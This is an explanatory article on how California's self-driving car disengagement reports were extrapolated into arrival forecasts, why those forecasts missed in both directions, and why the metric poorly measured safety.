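# Why self-driving cars arrived later than disengagement rates seemed to predict

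## Disengagement reports, promised dates and what arrived

A computer steers, brakes and accelerates a self-driving car using cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance by laser) and usually a detailed map. Google started a project to build one around 2009, which later became the company Waymo. By the mid-2010s carmakers and start-ups were testing such cars on California's public roads with a trained person at the wheel. From 2014 the state required them to report each year how often that person had to take over from the computer, an event called a disengagement. In the late 2010s the leading companies' disengagement rates fell fast, and many people took this to mean that cars needing no driver would arrive soon.

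Hardly any driverless cars were on the road by the dates executives had named. Driverless taxis arrived later, but sooner than some readings of the disengagement rates implied. Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

### Driver assistance and Level 4

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full self-driving in all conditions). Most new cars have some Level 1 features, such as automatic braking or lane-keeping. At Level 2, the car controls its own speed and steering while the driver keeps watching and stays ready to take over. *Still Waiting for Self-Driving Cars*, an article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, gives Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise as examples. Levels 1 and 2 are both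 driver assistance. However well a Level 2 car drives, its makers rely on a human to catch its mistakes. A Level 3 car takes complete control, but only in narrow circumstances such as slow traffic in good weather on approved roads.

Level 4 is the relevant level of automation for driverless taxis. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself without a human driver under stated conditions, such as place and weather. A Level 5 vehicle would do so under any conditions. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, calls Level 4 the highest level in use today.

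Those conditions are the car's operating domain (formally, its operational design domain), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours in which its makers designed it to drive. A domain can grow or shrink. Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, and a year later it offered freeway rides in five of its service areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year, but continued rides on city streets. The cars were still Level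 4, but their domain was smaller.

A company reaches driverless service in stages, for which California has separate permits. In supervised testing, the car drives itself on public roads while a trained safety driver watches the road and takes over when needed. In driverless testing, nobody sits at the wheel. A deployment permit then covers service to the public. Waymo moved through the later stages quickly in four cities in 2026. It announced on July 8, in *From the road* (2026), that it would soon remove the human specialist from behind the wheel in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, with its own employees as the first riders. By mid-September, members of the public were riding in all four cities.

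Driverless cars still get help from people. When a car's software can't determine how to proceed, because something blocks the route or a police officer is waving traffic through, staff can advise it from a distance, which is called remote assistance. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT whom Sataua interviewed, thinks driving with this help "is not autonomous driving." He has a point about the label, but remote assistants mostly give advice and don't steer. People in 2016 wanted to know when the driver's seat would be empty, and in the cars now in service it is.

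### What California counted

Not every takeover went into the reports. Until California rewrote its testing rules in 2026, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, required companies to report a safety driver's takeover only when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when "the safe operation ..." the driver to switch off the autonomous mode and "take immediate manual control". For a test car with no driver, a shutdown counted when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

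A safety driver who took the wheel just to end the day's test met neither condition. Whether safety had *required* a takeover was a judgment initially made by the company. Waymo wrote in an early 2017 post, *Accelerating the pace of learning*, that it set its "thresholds for disengages conservatively", which implies that a company could set its own thresholds.

Each report covered the twelve months to November 30 and was due by January 1. The company gave the autonomous miles each car drove on public roads each month. For each disengagement, it gave the type of road, whether anyone was at the wheel, and who or what ended the autonomous mode (the car itself, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger). It also had to describe the cause in language a non-technical person could follow. Forecasters relied on miles per disengagement, which is the miles driven divided by the number of disengagements.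 In 2016, for example, Waymo had 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, or roughly one every 5,100 miles.

The gaps in coverage matter as much as the definition. The California DMV, in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), lists what companies did not have to include:

- driving on private roads
- testing in other states
- simulation
- tests of systems below Level 3
- operations under a deployment permit

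Disengagement reports no longer included a company's miles once it moved from testing to service, and much of its practice had never been included. In 2016, Waymo drove more than a billion miles in simulation, compared with 635,868 on California's roads.

The amount of driving missing from the reports has grown since. All the companies with testing permits together drove a little over 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. In 2024 Waymo drove more than twice that distance in Phoenix with no human driver in the car, and California's disengagement reports include none of those miles because Phoenix is in Arizona. The California DMV also cautions that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but people still use them to compare companies.

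### The promised dates

Steven Shladover, an engineer who spent his career on automated transport at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype* for Scientific American in 2021. He placed the peak of optimism about five years earlier, when virtually every major carmaker and technology company was predicting widespread deployment by 2020.

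Several of the best-known individual promises appear in Victor Luckerson's May 2019 article for The Ringer, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks quoted at length that month in *AGI Has Been Delayed*. Two people dominate the list: Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, and Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project and then ran a start-up, Aurora.

| Who and when | The promise or hope | What had happened by then | Source |
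|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every large carmaker and technology company, about 2016 | Widespread deployment by 2020 | One small public service, in Phoenix | Scientific American |
| Urmson, while driverless cars were still years off | Driverless cars so plentiful by 2020 that his son would need no license | The same | Brooks |
| Musk, 2015 | "Complete autonomy" by 2017, and regulators' approval a year later | Driver assistance only | Brooks |
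| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | No such drive, even by May 2019 | Brooks |
| Musk, 2017 | Owners can safely sleep in their Teslas in about two years | Sleeping at the wheel still extremely dangerous | Brooks |
| Musk, April 2019 | A million cars in 2020 so reliable that nobody need pay attention | Driver assistance only | Brooks |
| Musk, later | Fully autonomous Teslas by the end of 2021 | A driver-assistance feature with the name Full Self Driving | Communications of the ACM |

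For six years running, Musk said his goal was at most about two years away. That alone should have led people to largely discount his later promises, and some did. When the 2019 promise turned into talk of a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) by 2020, Brooks replied by forecasting zero by December 31, 2020.

By 2018, much of the industry had already backed away from the promise of self-driving cars by 2020. Shladover recalls that the heads of Waymo, General Motors, Ford and Aurora were starting to say in public that automated driving would come gradually, beginning under constrained conditions in tightly restricted places.

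### What arrived

Brooks's forecast included a definition that works well as a test of arrival. The car must have no human safety driver, and it must take paying members of the public to destinations they choose, on ordinary streets alongside human drivers.

Waymo dates the first "truly self-driving ride on public roads" to the end of 2015. But in May 2019 Brooks wrote that every experimental deployment in the world still kept a safety person in the vehicle, and Waymo's trial in Phoenix was open to only 400 pre-approved people.

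Teoh and colleagues date Waymo's publicly accessible service to 2020 in Phoenix, 2022 in San Francisco and 2023 in Los Angeles. A public driverless taxi service therefore arrived in the year everyone had promised, but it was much smaller than what anyone in 2016 had meant by widespread deployment. Waymo drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver in 2020. It equates 270 million miles with a little over 300 human lifetimes of driving, so its driverless mileage that year was less than a tenth of what one person drives in a lifetime.

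Growth came later and was steep. In 2024 Waymo drove 20.9 million driverless miles in Phoenix, 13.5 million in San Francisco and about 5 million in Los Angeles. (The company's own term is "rider-only" miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car; on many of them the car was completely empty.) Its running total reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, in figures that Waymo publishes for five areas:

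| Area | Driverless miles through June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million |
| Austin | 21.1 million |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million |

Its rivals fared worse. Uber's program ended after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise, owned by General Motors, also ran driverless cars until one of them dragged a pedestrian in an accident and the public lost confidence in the company. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

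Tesla's cars arrived more than five years after the date Musk set in 2019, when he spoke of a million cars. In early 2026 he announced that the company's taxis in Austin would run without safety monitors in the car. About seven months later, on August 20, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be doing so. On September 3 Tesla said its taxis had passed one million miles without a monitor, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That was well under one percent of Waymo's total.

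Amazon's Zoox was carrying passengers in Las Vegas before Waymo arrived. In July 2026, Zoox was also preparing to open to the public in Austin and Miami (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas*).

Counts of Waymo's cities differ. Quartz (2026) named 11 in July. Waymo gave the number as 14 on September 1 in *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas* that Las Vegas opened on September 14. These dated openings support a count of 15. Aguilar Prieto, citing the company in mid-November, gives 13 "operating areas", perhaps because Waymo groups some cities together.

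Waymo may serve only a small part of a city on the list. In Las Vegas, it started with about 24 square miles around the Strip. It has moved more slowly outside the United States. Waymo planned to start paid service in London in September 2026, but Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* that the authorities had completed none of the three necessary approvals by late August. It hopes to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028.

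Whether self-driving cars arrived late depends on the forecast, as Urmson's case shows. Luckerson described Urmson as retreating from 2020 to a gradual arrival "over the next 30 to 50 years", and Brooks took this as evidence that the problem was very hard. A reader replying to Brooks's post quoted Urmson's interviews from that spring more fully. In one, Urmson expected small-scale deployments within five years and a phase-in over the 30 to 50 years after that. He was right about the small deployments, since Waymo had reached three cities by 2023, and the phase-in has hardly begun. In another, he expected tens of thousands of driverless vehicles on the road within five years. That was far too high, as Waymo's whole American fleet numbered only about 4,000 in May 2026.

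In a single season, one well-informed person made forecasts that were right about the first services but badly wrong about their size. Forecasts based on disengagement rates also missed in both directions. The fastest had driverless cars arriving years before they did, while slower ones put safe deployment around 2030 or later, which would make the taxis now on the streets of 15 cities early.

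## How disengagement rates were turned into forecasts

Anyone with a spreadsheet could use California's disengagement reports to forecast when self-driving cars would arrive. The forecasts used the same four steps, yet some were years too early and others years too late.

1. Choose a series. Most forecasters took miles per disengagement, either Waymo's or an average over the leading companies.
2. Fit a growth rate. If the figure grows by a similar factor every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line, and the slope of the line gives a doubling time (the time in which miles per disengagement doubles).
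3. Choose a human benchmark, for instance the distance an average American drives between crashes.
4. Extend the line until it reaches the benchmark, and read off the date.

With $M$ for the latest miles per disengagement, $B$ for the benchmark and $D$ for the doubling time in years, the arithmetic is

$$\text{years to wait} = D \times \log_2\frac{B}{M}.$$

A car that goes 10,000 miles per disengagement and has to reach 160,000 needs four doublings, which will take four years if the figure doubles every year. Engineers still fit growth rates in much this way. For example, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) estimates how much the logarithm of disengagements per mile changes each month, and cautions that a disengagement is not a crash.

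Comparing disengagements with crashes assumes that the safety driver prevented a crash every time, which surely overstates how often the cars would have crashed. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an earlier finding of one accident per 178 disengagements in California's first years of data. But those accidents happened with a safety driver there to prevent them, so the ratio doesn't show how many crashes there would have been without one. Forecasters used the disengagement reports anyway because they had little else. According to Claims Journal (2020), the reports were the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public.

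### Waymo's yearly figures

Waymo drove 97 percent of the autonomous test miles that companies reported in California in 2016, so the early trend lines were mostly Waymo's.

Waymo published the 2015 and 2016 figures in a post in early 2017, and the 2017 and 2018 figures in Waymo (2019). The 2015 mileage is from *Autonomous Vehicles Will Soon Be Safer Than Humans, Some Already Are* (2023), by the market research firm IDTechEx. The 2019 figures are from a Verge article reposted as *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*. The trade publication The Robot Report published the 2023 figures in *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) and the 2020 figures in an earlier article. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog took the 2025 figures from state data for *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

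| Year to November | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,000 | 341 | about 1,250 | |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 | 4.1 |
| 2017 | 352,000 | 63 | 5,595 | 1.09 |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | roughly 110 | 11,017 | 1.97 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | roughly 110 | about 13,200 | 1.20 |
| 2020 | 629,000 | 21 | 29,945 | 2.27 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 | 0.26 |
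| 2023 | 3,669,962 | 212 | 17,311 | |
| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | |

(The gaps are 2022 and 2024. None of the forecasts below relied on Waymo's figures for those years. Consumer Watchdog does note that 2025 was better than 2024.)

Secondary sources give conflicting values for several of these numbers, so recalculating them is safer than copying them. For 2021, another Verge article, reposted as *California autonomous cars miles disengagement waymo cruise 2021*, gives 0.126 disengagements per 1,000 miles and one per 7,200 miles in the same sentence, but the first figure works out at one per 7,900. For 2023, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives Waymo 59,996 miles per disengagement, three and a half times the 17,311 that the company's counts support. The 2023 figure also depends on which miles are counted. Including the 1.2 million test miles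 Waymo drove that year with nobody at the wheel would raise it from 17,311 to about 22,900.

The recipe works only if the yearly multiple is roughly constant, but Waymo's, shown in the last column of the table, ranged from 0.26 to 4.1. Some of that variation is chance. If disengagements occur at random, 21 of them in 629,000 miles is compatible with a true rate of one every 20,000 to 48,000 miles or so. The drop in 2021 was too large to be chance. That year Waymo introduced a new vehicle and moved much more of its testing into San Francisco.

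### A fourfold gain, continued for three years

The state's second year of reports, published on February 1, 2017, showed that Waymo's miles per disengagement had quadrupled. WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition* (2017), an article on a technology news site, then followed all four steps of the recipe.

The article used a benchmark of one crash per 165,000 miles for American drivers, taken from calculations by the news site Mashable. Since more than half of crashes go unreported, it also offered a stricter estimate of one per 80,000. On those numbers Waymo was 32 or 16 times worse than a human driver, if every disengagement counts as a crash. The article then supposed that the fourfold gain would repeat for three more years:

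$$5{,}128 \times 4^3 \approx 330{,}000 \text{ miles per disengagement.}$$

That is twice the distance between human crashes. The line would have crossed 165,000 around the middle of 2019.

Waymo's figure for 2019 was about 13,200 miles per disengagement, roughly one twenty-fifth of what the extrapolation predicted. Growth had already fallen short in 2017, when the gain was only 9 percent. WonderHowTo had called its forecast "highly speculative", and the growth rate came from just two data points, one of them from the first reports companies had ever filed. The same article had a better argument for optimism that did not depend on extrapolation. An unnamed industry source told the site that when developers replayed disengagements in simulation, many would not have led to a crash. If so, Waymo's cars might already have been nearly as safe as human drivers, but nobody outside the companies could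 check.

### How much the date depends on the choices

By early 2020, forecasters had five years of disengagement data, but it was still consistent with very different forecasts.

From 2015 to 2019, Waymo's miles per disengagement grew by a factor of 10.6, which means a doubling every 14 months. Leave out 2015 and the growth is only 2.6-fold in three years, a doubling every 26 months. There are reasons for leaving it out. It was the company's first report, and the quadrupling that followed never happened again. There are also reasons for keeping it, the main one being that nobody should casually throw away a fifth of a very short series. (The first state dataset ran from September 2014 to November 2015, so it covers more than a year, but correcting for this changes the doubling time by only about a week.)

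The benchmark is just as open. One crash per 165,000 miles is a natural choice. Another is one death per 100 million miles, which is roughly how often Americans die on the road. Projecting from November 2019 gives these dates:

| Growth rate | To one crash per 165,000 miles | To one death per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019, doubling in 14 months | early 2024 | about 2035 |
| 2016–2019, doubling in 26 months | late 2027 | 2048 |

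So the same reports support forecast dates 24 years apart. Because the formula takes a logarithm, getting the benchmark wrong by a factor of two shifts the date by only one doubling time, so WonderHowTo's choice between 80,000 and 165,000 miles hardly mattered. An error in the doubling time, however, lengthens or shortens the whole wait in proportion.

The death benchmark changes the forecast so much only because it is 600 times the crash benchmark. Using it assumes that the safety driver prevented a death at every disengagement, which nobody believes. If only one disengagement in a thousand would have killed someone, the target drops to 100,000 miles per disengagement and the dates return to 2023 and 2026. Whether the forecast falls in the 2020s or the 2040s therefore depends on the share of disengagements that would have ended in a serious crash, which the reports don't include.

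More data would not have made the forecasts accurate. Applying the same method to Waymo's figures from 2016 to 2025 gives a doubling time of nearly five years for miles per disengagement, and a forecast of one disengagement per 165,000 miles in about 2040. Waymo was already running driverless taxis for the public when it filed the last of those figures.

### Two forecasts from the log plot

Filip Piekniewski, who wrote a critical blog post about the disengagement reports every year, plotted five years of them on a logarithmic scale. In *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2020 update* (2020), he concluded that Waymo and Cruise were still about ten times worse than the upper bound of the human crash rate. He wrote that if the trend lines held, no safely deployable car should be expected for at least ten years, or until 2030 at the earliest.

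He gave no doubling time in the text, but the slower of the two growth rates above fits his conclusion. Ten years of doubling every 26 months would take Waymo from 13,200 to about 310,000 miles per disengagement, somewhat more than the usual estimates of how far human drivers go between crashes.

Piekniewski, though, bet that without a real breakthrough in AI, the curves would flatten near where they were and stay there for a long time. He was nearly right about the metric. Waymo's figure more than doubled the next year and then fell back, and in 2025 it was only about 1.5 times its 2019 level. But Waymo opened its driverless service to the public the same year he wrote, so the metric turned out not to determine when the service could start. His post gave a reason to expect this, since he also described the numbers as close to meaningless and thought the real risk lay in rare situations that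 they barely sampled.

A year later, IDTechEx's *Why Driving Will be Outlawed by 2050* (2021) drew a much more optimistic conclusion from the same kind of plot. It fitted a line to the average of each year's three best companies and projected that autonomous cars would match or exceed human safety by 2024. The leaders were at about 30,000 miles per disengagement and doubling yearly, so it projected that by 2046 they would cover all American travel, 3 trillion miles a year, without one disengagement, and that by 2050 they could supply the whole world's transport with fewer than one collision a year. The arithmetic is correct (going from 30,000 to 3 trillion takes about 26.6 doublings), but it assumes that a trend observed for about six years, in test cars with safety drivers, continues unchanged for another thirty.

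The trend slowed within months. IDTechEx's *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022) reported that the top three companies had improved only 1.5-fold in 2021, after more than doubling every year since 2015. Even that overstated the progress, because an average of each year's top three drops companies whose results have worsened and adds ones that had a lucky year. Waymo had fallen to seventh, and the Chinese companies AutoX and DiDi held two of the top three places with one disengagement each, in 50,100 and 41,000 miles of testing. A second disengagement would have halved either company's score, as IDTechEx pointed out about AutoX.

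Cruise did keep to IDTechEx's curve. Its miles per disengagement rose from 12,221 in 2019 to 28,520 in 2020, 41,700 in 2021 and nearly 96,000 in 2022, almost exactly doubling each year on average. For 2023 it reported no disengagements. California suspended its permits that October, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxis. Waymo, whose figure had fallen by three quarters in 2021, later built the largest driverless service in the country. Two companies are a small sample, but a forecaster who ranked them by miles per disengagement in 2022 would have wrongly expected Cruise to do better.

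By September 2023, IDTechEx had become more cautious, writing that autonomous vehicles were not yet as safe as humans or ready for widespread unsupervised use. It could now measure safety more directly, because Cruise had driven 590,000 miles in San Francisco in 2022 with no safety driver. Those cars had 15 collisions, or about one per 40,000 miles, while IDTechEx estimated that human drivers in the city have one per 107,000 miles. Cruise's cars with safety drivers had driven more than twice as far between disengagements as its driverless cars drove between collisions. A disengagement rate could therefore make a car look safer than it was, as well as less safe.

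IDTechEx's 2024 date now looks close to right, since Waymo drove about 39 million driverless miles that year. But the forecast assumed yearly doubling, a trend Waymo had stopped following three years earlier. Doubling each year from 30,000 miles per disengagement would have put Waymo at 240,000 by 2023, when it reported 17,311.

### Reliability growth models

Software engineers have a more careful way to extrapolate failures, called a reliability growth model. This is a statistical model of how failures become rarer as people test a system and fix the faults they find. In *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* (2018), Robert Merkel, a lecturer in software engineering at Monash University in Melbourne, tried two standard growth models on California's data. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fixed design kills no more people than human drivers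 do, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, and no company keeps its software fixed for that long. Merkel wanted to get around this problem with a model of improving software, because it might need far fewer miles.

He used data only from Waymo, which had driven 1.4 million test miles by the end of 2017, and Cruise, which had driven 141,000. None of the other 18 companies had reached 10,000. He measured testing progress by miles driven instead of calendar time because early testing was irregular. The state's files gave the date of each disengagement but mileage only by month, so he paired the running totals of miles and disengagements at the end of each month.

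The model that worked best was the Musa-Okumoto model, published in 1984. Its central assumption is that the failure rate declines exponentially with the number of failures found so far. Each discovery, with the repair that follows, cuts the rate by the same proportion:

$$\lambda = \lambda_0 e^{-\theta\mu}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the current number of disengagements per mile, $\lambda_0$ is the number at the start, $\mu$ is the expected total of disengagements so far, and $\theta$ measures how much each one teaches the engineers. Solving for the total after $\tau$ miles gives

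$$\mu(\tau) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln(1 + \lambda_0\theta\tau).$$

The total keeps growing forever, but more and more slowly.

Merkel first fitted the models to all the data. The Musa-Okumoto curve had a typical error of about 2.5 disengagements for each company, while the S-shaped Gompertz curve had an error of 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise. To test how well the models forecast, he then fitted each one to the first two thirds of the months and compared its predictions with the remaining third. The Gompertz fit did not produce a plausible result. The Musa-Okumoto predictions were broadly consistent with what happened, though Waymo had more disengagements than predicted and Cruise had fewer.

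Merkel called the predictive ability "surprisingly good", which seems fair for forecasts a few months ahead. But the errors for the two companies ran in opposite directions, so no single correction would fix both forecasts, which is a problem for anyone projecting over decades. Merkel acknowledged that the model assumes that testing practices stay the same and that California road miles track the whole effort, and he knew that Waymo was shifting its testing to Arizona and using simulation heavily. Neither company had yet asked to remove the safety driver, so he could not tell whether the models would stay accurate at the reliability that driverless service needs.

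His formula has a consequence that most of the trend-line forecasts ignored. Differentiating it gives the disengagement rate after $\tau$ miles, and turning that upside down gives miles per disengagement:

$$\lambda(\tau) = \frac{\lambda_0}{1+\lambda_0\theta\tau}, \qquad \frac{1}{\lambda(\tau)} = \frac{1}{\lambda_0} + \theta\tau.$$

Once testing is well under way, the disengagement rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the total miles driven, so a company has to double its total miles to double its miles per disengagement. If it tests at a steady pace, its miles per disengagement grow linearly, and each doubling takes longer than the last. To get the exponential growth that Piekniewski and IDTechEx drew on their plots, it has to expand its testing exponentially.

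Waymo had driven about 4.1 million test miles in California by November 2019. Under this model, going from 13,200 to 165,000 miles per disengagement would require 12.5 times as many total miles, or about 51 million. Reaching that total would take another 32 years at the 2019 pace of 1.45 million miles a year, but only a little over four if Waymo doubled its yearly testing every year. A forecaster who fits a line against the calendar is therefore also assuming something about future fleet sizes and budgets, usually without mentioning it.

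The one-over-miles rule fits only part of Waymo's later record. In 2017 the company nearly halved its California testing and its miles per disengagement barely changed, as the rule would predict. In 2020 it cut California testing by more than half, yet miles per disengagement more than doubled, which the rule can't explain. Waymo also drove outside California, but including those miles doesn't make the rule fit. Its total road mileage grew fourfold, from about 2.5 million at the start of 2017 to over 10 million at the end of 2018, while miles per disengagement only roughly doubled.

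### Different models, different futures

Later researchers had to choose which model to use. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Min and colleagues, 2021) found that the Gompertz model was the best fit for Waymo's and Cruise's data from the two years to November 2019. Merkel had found the reverse on the earlier data.

The choice of model matters because it changes the forecast. In the Gompertz model, the number of failures to find is finite, and as they run out the failure rate falls exponentially with miles driven. In the Musa-Okumoto model, there is always another failure, and the rate falls only as one over miles. Two curves can be close together over the miles already driven and still give very different forecasts of the point where deaths become as rare as with human drivers.

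*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) concludes that nobody can pick the best model for a given car in advance, because outsiders know so little about how its software learns. It recommends continually checking each model's forecasts against what happens. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also uses the pattern of past forecasting errors to correct the next forecasts, a technique called recalibration. This made predictions more accurate on 51 months of Waymo data. Recalibration works for the distance to the next disengagement, which is mostly what these models predict, because forecasts can be compared with outcomes. A forecast for a date ten or twenty years away has no past errors to use for correction.

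The sensitivity is easiest to see in a third model, a power law in which the failure rate is proportional to cumulative miles raised to the power $-\beta$. The late stage of Musa-Okumoto is the special case $\beta = 1$. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2024) calculates, from illustrative starting values, that reaching a target of one death per 100 million miles would require $(2\times10^6)^{1/\beta}$ test miles.

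| Exponent $\beta$ | Test miles required |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about $10^{21}$ |
| 0.5 | 4 trillion |
| 0.55 | about 290 billion |
| 1 | 2 million |

Perrone gives the values for 0.3 and 0.5, and the other two follow from his formula. Waymo's record for 2017 and 2018 implies an exponent of 0.55, because reliability about doubled with four times the miles. Moving from 0.5 to 0.55 divides the requirement by 14, and a handful of noisy annual figures is too little data to measure the exponent that precisely. Perrone, who founded a robotics company, concludes that limits on reliability and computing power could delay cars that drive anywhere in any weather (Level 5) by up to several decades, while services in restricted settings could come much sooner. Driverless taxis are Level 4, so their arrival doesn't contradict his conclusion.

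### Which dates came from the rates

WonderHowTo, Piekniewski and IDTechEx calculated their dates, some of them conditional, from California's disengagement figures. Merkel calculated future disengagements but named no year for driverless cars. Perrone's forecast of decades came from a growth model with illustrative numbers, not from the California figures.

Other writers reported the rates without calculating a date from them. Insurance Journal (2018) reported the new figures and said separately that the arrival of autonomous vehicles in large numbers "could be a decade or more away". Waymo presented its falling rate in 2017 as a sign of progress and wrote that it was "closer to the day" when the technology would make a difference, but gave no date. Its 2019 post gave no date either.

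Most of the executives' promises can't have been based on the published trend, because they came before it. Nobody outside the companies could compare two years of reports until February 2017, after the industry had made its promises for 2020. Urmson would have seen internal test data long before the public saw any, but his hope about his son's license is weak evidence that he fitted a curve to it. Musk made his promise in April 2019, but Tesla reported only 12.2 autonomous test miles in California that year, too few to fit a trend.

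## The view that the rate measured the wrong thing

By early 2020 the companies with the best-known disengagement rates were telling people to ignore them. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, wrote that January that it was "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service. A month later Waymo posted on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into what its system could do, as Claims Journal reported. If the companies were right, the forecasts failed because miles per disengagement measured neither safety nor readiness, so extrapolating from it could not reliably predict when the cars would arrive.

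Both companies had an interest in saying this, and both cited the rate when it made them look good. In February 2019, Waymo had published a post with a chart announcing a 96 percent increase in miles between disengagements. Thirteen months after Vogt's post, Cruise reported on its blog that it had averaged one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles in 2020, and one per 60,000 in the second half of the year, according to The Robot Report. Most of the industry's objections hold up despite that interest, though Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer, thought that some were valid and others came across "as disingenuous".

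A small formula helps to keep them apart. Let $h$ be the number of dangerous errors a car makes per mile, $s$ the share of those errors that the safety driver or the car's own checks catch, $f$ the number of unnecessary takeovers per mile, and $r$ the share of all takeovers that the company reports. The published rate is then

$$d = r\,(s h + f).$$

Forecasters wanted $h$, and California published $d$. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 20,000 miles, its driver catches all of them, and the driver also takes over needlessly once every 5,000 miles. If the company reports everything, it goes 4,000 miles per disengagement. Now suppose it trains its drivers to hold back, and needless takeovers fall to one per 50,000 miles. The figure rises to about 14,300, though the car drives exactly as it did before. (These numbers are invented. Nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.)

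### What the companies counted

Apple is the clearest case of a company changing $r$. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, wrote in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) that Apple listed every type of disengagement, including ordinary software warnings, for the first half of the 2018 reporting year. It then tracked only significant ones, and its numbers became much better. Apple averaged about one mile per disengagement in 2018 and 118 in 2019. Its cars may also have improved, but the change in counting probably accounts for most of the gain.

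Apple's early habits also dominate any industry total. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025), a Czech study, counted 100,018 disengagements in the reports of 12 companies from 2015 to 2022. Apple filed 83,423 of them, while Waymo, with about seven times as many cars, filed 1,181.

Cruise's 2019 figures show a milder version of the problem. The company said it reported the two halves of the year separately because upgrades and new testing procedures had sharply cut its disengagements. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* gives 43 disengagements in 328,285 miles for the first half, or one per 7,635 miles. The full-year totals imply about 25 in the remaining 502,755 miles, or one per 20,000. The reports don't show how much of the drop came from the upgrades and how much from the new procedures,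 which may not reflect progress.

Outsiders would have found it hard to do their own count from the written descriptions, because companies mostly filled them in from templates. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* found only 312 distinct descriptions among the 6,584 disengagements in the 2023 reports, so each appeared 21 times on average. The paper also summarizes the work of another group, which tried to turn the descriptions into virtual test scenarios but often found too little detail to reconstruct what had happened.

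### Cautious drivers and easy roads

Companies train safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, as other people on the road would want. Vogt compared it to sitting in the back seat of a human-driven car and wanting to grab the wheel. In the post quoted in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he wrote that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy to other motorists, or in situations the car could have handled. The Czech study cites an analysis of 5,731 disengagement records from 2022 and 2023, which found that human drivers had started 86 percent of them. So the count depends heavily on what each company tells its drivers, and a company that tells them to be more cautious looks worse.

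Publishing the count could also change the drivers' behavior. Urmson, by then at Aurora, worried that if the company or the public judged a team by its disengagement rate, its drivers might have an "odd incentive" not to engage the autonomous mode at difficult moments. A team can improve its rate that way while learning less about the situations it most needs to practice.

The choice of roads has a similar effect. In 2016, 112 of Waymo's 124 disengagements happened on streets and none on interstates or freeways, according to Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements*. A company could therefore have raised its average by driving more on freeways. The size of this effect can't be calculated, because companies had to report the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove. In 2019 Cruise did all its California testing in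 San Francisco, while Waymo and Zoox also drove in suburbs. Vogt was defending Cruise, whose own routes were hard, when he accused unnamed companies of choosing demonstration routes that avoided cyclists, pedestrians and difficult maneuvers, "all in order to limit the number of disengagements".

### Takeovers and crashes

Waymo and other sophisticated teams replay a takeover in simulation to see what the car would have done without it. Templeton lists the possible results: the takeover may have been unnecessary, or the car may have been stuck but safe, about to break a traffic rule without hitting anyone, or about to drift out of its lane with no other car nearby. Only some replays end in contact, which can range from a scrape to a death. Disengagements started by the software also vary in seriousness, because the software constantly tests itself and engineers decide which failed tests are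 bad enough to hand over control. A California report counted all of these disengagements equally.

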